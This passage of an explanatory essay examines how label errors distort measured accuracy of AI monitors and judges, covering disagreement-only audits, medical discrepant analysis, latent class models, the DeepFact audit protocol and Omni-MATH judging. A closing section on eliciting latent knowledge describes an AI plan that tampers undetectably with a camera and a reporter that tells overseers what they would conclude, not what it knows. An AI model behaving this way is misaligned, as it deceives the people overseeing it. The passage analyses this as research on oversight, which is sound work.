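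If labelers cite sources with dates, an experimenter can distinguish labels that were always wrong from labels that have gone out of date. For example, if a new labeler replaces "Keir Starmer" with "Andy Burnham" and cites a government page from July 2026, the experimenter can see that the old label was correct in 2025. The citations can also show that two labelers who agree were reading the same web page.

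Without an "ambiguous" option, labelers have to guess on unclear items, and a monitor that makes the opposite guess is marked wrong. Discarding those items is also a poor solution, because they tend to be the difficult ones. The FDA suggests calculating a test's performance twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. *Hard or Mislabeled?* applies a similar check to images that all 66 of its main classifiers get wrong. It finds that 61% of them have a wrong label, and the figure stays between 60% and 63% whichever way the unsure cases are counted.

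The choice of labelers mattered more in that study. The 61% comes from one human relabeling of the images, and another gives 69%. Across the whole dataset, the two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The error counts in the HH-RLHF audit varied even more. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. When the figures depend this heavily on the labeler, an experimenter should report all of them.

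An experimenter can report several scores and still trust some more than others. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae against two sets of labels for the same 76 images, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from another model that had learned partly from the same expert data. The second score is higher mostly because the two models share mistakes, so the first is the better estimate of the model's accuracy.

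### Why re-checking only the disagreements misleads

Experimenters often save effort with a *disagreement-only audit*, in which they re-check an item only if the monitor and the label differ. This can make the monitor's score less accurate even if the new labeler never makes a mistake.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 true-or-false labels are wrong. The monitor is right on 20 of those items and on 830 of the other 940.

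| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | 830 agreements | 20 disagreements |
| Monitor wrong | 110 disagreements | 40 agreements |

The monitor's true accuracy is 85%. It matches the label on 870 of the 1,000 items, so its measured accuracy is 87%. The experimenter re-checks the 130 disagreements and corrects the 20 wrong labels among them, which raises the score to 89%. Every correction was right, but the score is now 4 points too high instead of 2, because the re-check left out the 40 items on which the monitor and the label were both wrong.

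In the notation used earlier, where *a* is true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong labels and *s* the share of items on which both are wrong, the score before the audit is a − e + 2s. The audit corrects the wrong labels on which the monitor was right, a share of e − s, so

score after the audit = (a − e + 2s) + (e − s) = a + s

A perfect disagreement-only audit therefore overstates accuracy by exactly *s*. If the monitor repeats more than a third of the wrong labels, the audited score is further from the true accuracy than the unaudited score. If the errors in the example had been independent, *s* would have been only 0.9%, and the audit would have made the score clearly more accurate, moving it from 80.8% to 85.9%. But the experimenter can't learn *s* from the disagreements.

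A careless labeler can inflate the score further. If the experimenter settled the 130 disagreements by coin toss, about 65 labels would change to match the monitor, and its accuracy would appear to be 93.5%. The FDA makes the same point about coin flips in medical studies. An audit of this kind can only turn disagreements into agreements, so the score can't go down.

The remedy is to re-check some agreements as well. In the example, a random fifth of the 870 agreements is 174 items, of which about 8 will have wrong labels. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40 wrong labels among all the agreements, so the corrected number of right verdicts is 20 + 870 − 40 = 850, or 85%. The sampling error is about 2.4 points either way. The experimenter re-checks 304 items instead of 1,000.

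Auditing only the disagreements can still show whether the monitor or the original labeler is right more often. The labels were right in 110 of the 130 disagreements and the monitor in 20, so the labels are 9 points more accurate. The agreements don't affect this gap, because on those items both are right or both are wrong. For the same reason, an experimenter who only wants to know which of two monitors is more accurate can re-check just the items where they differ.

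#### The medical debate over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. It was already widely used when Lipman and Astles (1998) examined its effects in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*.

In an example from the FDA guidance, 51 of 220 people have the disease. The new test detects 44 of them, so its recall (which doctors call sensitivity) is 86.3%. The old test also misses 6 of the people the new test misses. If the researchers re-test only the disagreements, those 6 still count as healthy, and the revised table gives a recall of 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. Agreement between the tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right for only 96.4% of people. The FDA says it knows of no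 valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity by re-checking disagreements alone.

Critics such as Hadgu raised the problem in the 1990s, and Green and others responded. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes the debate as partly about whether discrepant analysis, though biased, was better than keeping the original figure. Errors in the older test usually make a new test look worse than it is, while discrepant analysis always raises the new test's estimated performance, so the two biases might roughly cancel. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the original or the revised figure can be closer to the truth, depending on the pattern of errors.

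Hawkins and colleagues' own numerical example favors discrepant analysis over no re-checking. Of 3,000 people, 2,000 are positive by the older test, and the new test detects 1,800 of those, an apparent recall of 90%. Applying a perfect third test to 200 people from each of the four combinations of results gives an estimate of 95.6%. By our calculation, discrepant analysis, which re-checks only the disagreements, would have given 98.6%, which is wrong but closer to that estimate than 90% is. Sampling all four groups is better than either. Hawkins and colleagues needed 800 of the expensive tests to estimate recall this way to within 1.4 points, and they calculate that comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450.

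The choice of third test also matters. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviewed studies of a new test that detects stomach infections by copying DNA. The studies settled disagreements between the new test and standard methods by using other tests that copy DNA, which the reviewers expected to favor the new one. When only the new test had found an infection, the third test did generally support it, but when only the standard methods had found one, the third test more often supported them. An experimenter who uses a similar model to settle disagreements between a model-based monitor and human labels also risks favoring the monitor.

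The practice continues. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, published in October 2026, investigated 62 discrepant results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive cases had "improved" to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled discrepancies better, publishing what its investigation found without changing the performance figures. Audits of AI benchmarks often have the same weakness. When Nahum and colleagues corrected their four datasets, for example, experts saw only the items on which the models disagreed with the label.

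### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Many diseases have no perfect test, but researchers can still estimate how accurate several imperfect tests are from how often those tests agree. They use a *latent class model*, which treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of results.

A simple version applies to three labelers who judge the same statements true or false. Assume that they err independently, that each does better than guessing, and that each is as accurate on true statements as on false ones. Labelers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

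q₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Three labelers give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, which is just enough to solve for them:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the statements, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8 and labeler 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3, using only the agreement rates and not the true answers.

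Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are two error rates for each test and the rate of disease in each population. Each population yields a two-by-two table of results with a known total, which provides three independent numbers, so the two populations give six equations. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This assumption would be doubtful for a monitor tested on one easy and one hard set of questions.

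Dawid and Skene published a version for human observers in 1979, and researchers still use it to combine the work of many labelers. It starts with something like a majority vote on each item, then estimates each labeler's error rates by comparing their labels with the results of those votes. Next, it recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the labelers who seem more accurate, so one accurate labeler can outvote two poor ones. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

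In their basic form, all three methods assume that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Correlated errors can reverse their conclusions. Suppose two language models are each right on 80% of statements and a human expert is right on 90%. The models learned from much the same text, so they make mostly the same mistakes and agree on 95% of the statements. The expert's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so the expert agrees with each model on 74%. The formula counts the models' shared mistakes as evidence that they are right, so it estimates their accuracy at 97% and the expert's at 75%.

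Those three agreement rates fit both explanations equally well, so collecting more statements of the same kind won't show which is correct. The FDA warns of this problem and recommends reporting results from a range of models and assumptions.

Correlated errors are common in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons. Different tests may measure the same substance in the blood, and all of them may be worse at detecting mild cases. Similarly, monitors and labelers may rely on the same source and may all struggle with the hardest questions. More elaborate latent class models allow for some dependence, but the usual ones are difficult to implement, according to Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. The analyst also has to know, or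 guess, which tests share errors.

These methods may still be better than making no correction. In a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. We are cautious about applying this result to language models, whose errors may be more strongly correlated than those of the simulated tests. In the example above, scoring the models against the expert's imperfect labels would give them 74%, much closer to their true 80% than the formula's 97%.

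### What agreement between labelers shows

Disagreement between labelers sets a minimum on their error rate. If two labelers give opposite verdicts on 10% of the items, and each item has one right answer, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Two labelers who always agree could still be wrong on any number of items, although researchers often report high agreement as evidence that the labels are good.

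Agreement among labelers is stronger or weaker evidence of truth depending on why they agree. If three labelers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict on a true-or-false item is wrong only about once in 700 cases. If all three look up the answer on the same Wikipedia page, their unanimous verdict is about as reliable as that page. Clear instructions also raise agreement, even if they define the wrong property. For example, two labelers who carefully apply a faithfulness criterion will agree that a true but unsupported claim is a hallucination.

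Agreement is better evidence that a label is correct if the labelers work separately, use different sources and do well on known-answer items. Asking three language models instead of one may add little if they learned from similar data. Disagreement doesn't always mean poor work. In the HH-RLHF audit, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. Experts who still disagree after comparing their evidence may have found a question without a single right answer.

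### Matching the symptoms to a cause

When many different methods fail on the same item, an experimenter has reason to suspect the label even before anyone relabels the item. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* got wrong, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A further 26% were correctly labeled but showed several labeled objects, so another answer might also have been defensible. Only 11% were correctly labeled and showed a single kind of object. Deleting every item that all methods get wrong would remove these genuine failures along with the bad labels.

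A score can also be too high to come from correct answers alone. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents were wrong, yet the best models matched 98.8% of the labels in the collection's test set. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a model with that score repeats the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the documents, and its true accuracy is at most about 91%. The paper also found that most of the documents carry identification codes from a lawsuit, which a model can use as a shortcut. A classifier that used only those codes was 69% accurate.

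Shared errors don't always push a score above the proportion of correct labels, so it helps to look at the items whose labels are known to be wrong. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) does this for speech recognition. It finds places where the reference transcript contradicts the recording and measures how often a model reproduces the transcript's mistake. A panel of other models found 1,113 such places in 745 recordings. If a model writes down a word that is in the transcript but that nobody spoke, it has probably adapted to the benchmark.

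With true-or-false labels, a monitor that is wrong about a mislabeled item always agrees with the label, so the experimenter should instead compare its error rates on mislabeled and correctly labeled items. In our example of 1,000 items, the monitor is wrong on 67% of the mislabeled items and 12% of the rest. This gap shows that the monitor is wrong more often where the labels are wrong, but not why. The monitor may have learned from similar labels, or the mislabeled items may be harder.

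| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor fails on known-answer items | Faulty monitor | Vary topic, length and wording to find where it fails |
| Labelers fail on known-answer items | Unclear instructions or unreliable labelers | Revise the instructions and relabel a random sample |
| Both do well on known-answer items but often disagree elsewhere | Different target properties, or harder items | Compare the definitions, then relabel blind with evidence |
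| Many different monitors fail on the same items | Wrong or ambiguous labels | Relabel those items and a random sample, allowing "ambiguous" |
| New labelers side with the monitor and cite newer evidence | Outdated labels | Add dates to the questions and update the answers |
| The score is higher than the share of correct labels | Shared errors | Compare the monitor's error rates on mislabeled and correctly labeled items |
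| The score stays high when the monitor can't see the content | A shortcut in the test items | Balance length, wording and format, then retest |
| Experts still disagree after comparing evidence | An ambiguous question | Score the item under each defensible answer |

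## Can the models under test help to correct the labels?

Models can find label errors that people miss, and specialists who weigh a model's evidence can produce much better labels than they do alone. But the errors that remain tend to be ones the model also makes, so testing it against the corrected labels can overstate its accuracy.

SAFE, a fact-checker from Google DeepMind, is an early example from 2024. It splits an answer into separate facts, searches Google for each one and judges whether the search snippets support it. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements with human raters. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". His objection is fair, because a checker can beat hurried raters and still be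 unreliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

### Specialists working alone

A team at Amazon and Duke University later ran a test with specialists while building a fact-checker for deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. The team expected the checker to be the hard part but found the benchmark at least as hard to build, according to Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

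For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had each published a first-author paper in the relevant field. The students proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set covers 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part. The students labeled a sample of claims, weighted towards those that were important or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful.

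The 621 test claims included 143 hidden items with known answers. The researchers made 120 of them by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. For example, they changed a report's figure for farm soils from about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of these items correctly.

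Faulty known answers don't explain the low score. When the researchers later revealed the items and how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues propose a protocol called *audit-then-score*, in which labels stay open to challenge. Each label comes with a written rationale, and each round has four steps.

1. A model, the *challenger*, judges every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
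2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An *auditor* compares this evidence with the recorded rationale and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The experimenter scores the challenger against the revised labels.

The students audited three challengers in turn. They did not know how good each one was, and the researchers warned them that both the challenger and their own labels contained mistakes. The second and third challengers were both DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checker, which summarizes whole documents and then runs follow-up queries about details the summaries omit.

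| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Labels right on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, but the three audits took only about a third of the time spent on the test set. Running DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about another $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers this to $0.21, with some loss of accuracy. Auditing fewer disputes would also save money. In a replay of the students' decisions, auditing a random half of the disputes in each round gave 85.3% after round 3, and auditing three-quarters gave 89.5%.

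By rounds 2 and 3, the students spent less than a third as long on each claim as in round 0. Huang and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity with the reports, but the students would also have sped up if they had become more willing to accept the challenger's verdict.

The decisions in round 1 show how far the students deferred to the challenger. These are the results for the known-answer items.

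| Student alone | Challenger | Student after audit | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The challenger alone was right on 72.7% of the items, so the audited labels were better than either the students' or the challenger's. On 63 items, exactly one of the two was right. The students settled 51 of these correctly, but would have settled only 40 correctly if they had accepted every challenge. This is good evidence that they were weighing the challenger's arguments and not just giving in.

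A stricter rule, which changed a label only if a human auditor and an AI auditor both agreed, made little difference. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in round 2 and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3, a difference of one item.

The researchers also had the three challengers audit one another. In every pairing, the resulting labels were more accurate on the known-answer items than the audited model had been alone. A weaker model auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the evidence the models find, not the auditor's skill, limits accuracy. They plan to use AI auditors for most future updates. But all three models ran on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a model can catch mistakes that its whole family makes.

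### How much the known-answer items can show

Since 120 of the 143 known-answer items are unsupported, a labeler who called every claim "unsupported" would score 84%. The students scored lower than that both when working alone and after the first audit, and their final score of 90.9% is only 7 points higher.

The students were still doing something useful, because they did not know the proportions, and only 27% of the other test claims turned out to be unsupported. But a score on such a lopsided set depends heavily on how suspicious the labeler is, as a comparison of two hypothetical labelers shows.

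| | Trusting | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 55% | 90% |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 5% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the known-answer items | 61% | 85% |
| Accuracy if 27% of claims are unsupported | 84% | 68% |

Switching from the first column to the second would look like a great improvement on the known-answer items, but it would make the labels on ordinary claims much worse.

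Some of the improvement is certainly real. The students had 87 items right at the start, so they caught at most 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 73%. At the end they had 130 right. No more than 23 of those can be supported claims, so they caught at least 107 planted errors, or 89%. The overall scores don't show whether they also began to reject more sound claims. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 accepted 91.9% of the claims labeled "supported", so its verdicts did not push them to reject everything. But those labels had already been through an audit of the same model's verdicts, which weakens this evidence.

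Part of the gain may also come from checking a label a second time. An auditor who learns that a label is in dispute has a reason to reconsider it, even without seeing the challenger's evidence. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed a group of students who re-checked the same disputed claims without help.

#### Planted and natural errors

The researchers based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen AI systems make, such as citing the wrong paper or turning "among the factors" into "the primary factor", so the errors are more realistic than random edits. Each one still has a definite answer, which a labeler can often find by opening a single source.

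Natural errors can be harder to identify. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The claim is labeled "inconclusive" because recent surveys describe the method as promising but don't establish that it is better than the alternatives. To judge such a claim, a labeler has to know the field and decide how much evidence "most promising" requires. The known-answer items hardly test this judgment, since the supported ones are all narrow claims with a citation.

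The 90.9% is therefore best read as accuracy on a particular kind of planted test. About a month after the audits, the students relabeled the natural claims while able to see the models' verdicts, and their new labels matched the old ones 92.7% of the time. The students were consistent, but they could have made the same mistakes both times.

### Checks on other datasets

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and re-examined the items on which it disagreed with the label.

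| Dataset | Disagreements | Accuracy by original labels | Estimate after re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 of 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 36 of 200 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 90 of 200 | 55.0% | none given |

Nobody re-examined the agreements, so these estimates have the upward bias of any disagreement-only audit. They also have weaknesses of their own.

SciFact pairs scientific claims with the abstracts of papers. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the researchers found that the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer was labeled "supported", but the study had only failed to find a convincing link for common variants of the gene. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's rationale with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They could not decide in 7 cases, and preferred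 DeepFact-Eval's rationale in 4 of the remaining 10.

The 94.7% accuracy depends on counting all 12 cases in the first group as correct verdicts and applying the 4-in-10 rate to all 17 in the second, including the undecided cases. Counting only the 4 cases that experts decided in the model's favor gives an accuracy of 86.7%. Adding the 12 from the first group raises this to 93.1%, but a label may still be true even if its abstract doesn't justify it. When the experts reached a decision, they sided with the original label more often than with the model.

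The Factcheck-Bench estimate is harder to follow. The paper's own re-examination of the disputed labels attributed 32 of the 36 disagreements to probable faults in the labels. Counting all 32 in the model's favor would give 98.0%, while 93.0% corresponds to counting only 22. Some of the disputed claims, such as the claim that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable", have no clear answer, so a disagreement about them is neither a success nor a failure for the model.

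On ExpertQA, the researchers set aside 14 disputed sentences that state no checkable fact, then had experts relabel 30 of the remaining 76. The experts sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of the 30. They could not see either verdict, which strengthens the result, but they could consult language models, so some of their verdicts may have repeated a mistake that DeepFact-Eval had also made.

### Do the labels drift towards the models' mistakes?

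If models propose the corrections, mistakes the models share can end up in the labels. The round 1 decisions already contain a mild form of this problem. The following counts come from the percentages in the table of decisions, with every verdict counted as either "supported" or "unsupported".

| Known-answer items in round 1 | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 56 | 28 |
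| Wrong labels that the challenger repeats | 16 (29%) | 20 (71%) |
| Challenger's accuracy by these labels | 55.9% | 81.1% |
| Challenger's true accuracy | 72.7% | 72.7% |

The audit halved the number of wrong labels, but most of the errors it removed were ones the challenger did not share. Of the 20 shared errors that remained, 16 had never been in dispute, and the challenger had persuaded the students to make the other 4. The challenger's measured score went from 17 points too low to 8 points too high.

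A later challenger can correct these labels only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Better challengers may therefore leave fewer errors but agree on a larger share of those that remain. Using challengers from several developers should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

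People can also move towards a model's opinion when they review its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers tagged the themes in conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Both tasks required some interpretation, which makes it easy to adopt a plausible suggestion. The students in the *DeepFact* study first labeled every claim themselves, and in round 1 they resisted 19 of the 23 wrong challenges to a correct label. Anchoring was evidently weaker there, but it may be stronger on natural claims, where a wrong argument can be harder to refute.

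Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the models' style of reasoning or search habits. They propose these safeguards:

- start an audit only if the new challenger beats the current labels on the known-answer items
- keep monitoring the labels' accuracy on those items
- have experts re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts
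- publish each version with a log of its changes, and report scores with the version number

The known-answer items are the most valuable of these, because agreement between models can't change their answers. But they can reveal drift only on errors like the planted ones, and they stop being a fair test if future models learn them from the published benchmark. The 5% limit would allow about 31 changed verdicts on the test set before experts had to re-audit the labels. That re-audit should also be blind and include some undisputed claims.

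#### DeepFact-Eval's lead over other checkers

Circularity also affects the comparison between fact-checkers. On the final labels, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for GPT-Researcher, the best of the other systems, and 55.9% for SAFE. DeepFact-Eval had challenged the labels in two rounds. The researchers gave GPT-Researcher and SAFE no such opportunity because neither had outperformed DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items.

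DeepFact-Eval is probably more accurate than GPT-Researcher, though the size of its lead is less certain. After round 3, 9.1% of the labels on the known-answer items were wrong. If the same share of all the labels were wrong, the two systems could be equally accurate only if DeepFact-Eval repeated more than three-quarters of those errors and GPT-Researcher avoided those same ones. In the version published at a conference in July 2026, Huang and colleagues describe these scores as results on a "frozen" release, which at least gives every later system the same labels.

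### Using models to choose what people check

Models can also just flag suspicious labels, without arguing for a replacement. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, on a test of which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Of the 4,917 items, they flagged 363 on which at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5 disputed the label. Three lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item, without seeing the old label or the models' choices. The researchers adopted a sense if at least two lexicographers chose it.

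The lexicographers' choices changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers removed the other 56 items because the lexicographers either could not answer or each chose a different answer. In one correction, the old label for "the past week" was a seven-day period starting on Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose any period of seven days.

Hiding the source of each verdict is better than showing auditors the model's case, although the interface highlighted the senses that the models or earlier annotators had found plausible. Selection is still a problem because a label could change only if the models disputed it. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives language models a "structural tailwind" on the revised test. They checked whether models from other developers also gained from the corrections. Such gains show that the changes don't favor only GPT-5.5, but they would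 also occur if models from different developers made the same mistakes.

Human review is essential here because a majority of models can easily be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the tested models agreed on an answer that differed from the label. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these and judged the label correct in 65.4% and wrong in 23.8%. For the rest, it was either uncertain or judged both the label and the models' answer wrong. By this count, adopting the models' answers would have fixed 238 labels but replaced 653 correct ones with wrong answers.

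A disagreement may also come from a fault that a new label can't fix. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that treats each disagreement as a possible label error, unclear guideline or mistake by the judge model, and sends it for the appropriate fix. The workflow also uses hidden items with known answers to check the raters.

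According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an experimenter who corrects a label or scoring rule can rescore the models' saved answers, but the models have to answer again if the question or its source text changes. For example, replacing "Keir Starmer" with "Andy Burnham" as the reference answer would only require rescoring. Adding a date to the question would require new answers, because a model that named the current Prime Minister might have named someone else if the question had specified 1 January 2026.

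## What changes when models know more than their labelers?

Every remedy so far depends on someone being able to recognize the right answer when shown the evidence, which becomes less likely as models improve. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study, working alone, scored only 60.8% on claims in their own fields whose answers were already known. When a model knows more than any available labeler, the labeler can mistake its correct answers for errors and will label a false answer "true" if it is convincing enough.

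### Grading models that outperform the judge

A weak judge can distort scores even when there is a reference answer to compare with. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems with its own judge, a model called Omni-Judge. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared Omni-Judge with a stronger judge, GPT-5 mini. To remove other sources of error, a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them, and set aside 247 that can't be graded properly by comparing answers, mostly because they ask for a proof or an estimate or refer to a picture. The result is called Omni-MATH-2. Five leading models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both judges graded all the answers.

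| Model | Score by Omni-Judge | Score by GPT-5 mini | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

By Omni-Judge's verdicts, Gemini and GPT-5 are tied. By GPT-5 mini's, Gemini is 5.4 points ahead and moves from third place to first.

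Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They attributed 14 disagreements to faults in the problem or the reference answer. Leaving those aside, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases, or 96.4%. Its usual error was failing to recognize that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6.

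GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point, but the two judges disagreed on many of its answers. By our calculation, Omni-Judge rejected about 191 that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 270 of GPT-5's answers, or 6.5%, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. Its errors on Gemini's answers were mostly in one direction. Errors at the same rates for every model would have kept the ranking intact, but Omni-Judge's error rates differed between models, most of all on the hardest problems, which best separate strong models.

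The 96.4% covers only disputes about one model's answers. Nobody checked the answers on which the judges agreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The mathematicians also consulted a panel of language models, including GPT-5, on difficult cases.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a bad reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the reference, marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because it treated the infinite family as equivalent to the four pairs. For 28 of the problems set aside, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't answer without the missing picture, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong.

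### Reporting what the model knows, or what a person would conclude

Mathematicians could settle the disputes in Omni-MATH-2, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which nobody can. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its *predictor* takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

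A plan might involve tampering with the camera so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable training answers only for plans that are simple enough for them to follow.

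Two different reporters would get all of those training answers right. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor knows into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | there | there | there |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | gone | gone | gone |
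| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily | Obvious fake image | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | Diamond | there | gone | there |

The first three rows don't distinguish the reporters, and the human label in the fourth is wrong. Adding more cases like the fourth to a test would only penalize the direct translator. If such cases get into the training data, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelers' mistakes aside because their argument holds without them. Even with perfect labels on the easy cases, the two reporters have identical training scores, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

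This worst-case argument doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly, since the predictor already has the information. But an experimenter with only human labels could not confirm this.

Indirect tests can also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations a person would consider compatible with the video.

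Labels can separate the two reporters if the labeler knows something that the simulated person doesn't. For example, an experimenter could secretly swap the diamond for a fake and label the video "gone". A reporter that simulates someone who sees only the video would then be wrong. But a reporter that simulates the experimenter would still pass, and experimenters can't stage tampering that no one understands. Even a direct translator reports only what the predictor knows, including its mistakes. A probe that follows a model's judgement of its own answers has the same limit.

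### Weak models as stand-ins for human labelers

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising models far more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a substitute in which a small model takes the place of the human labeler. They used models from the GPT-4 family.

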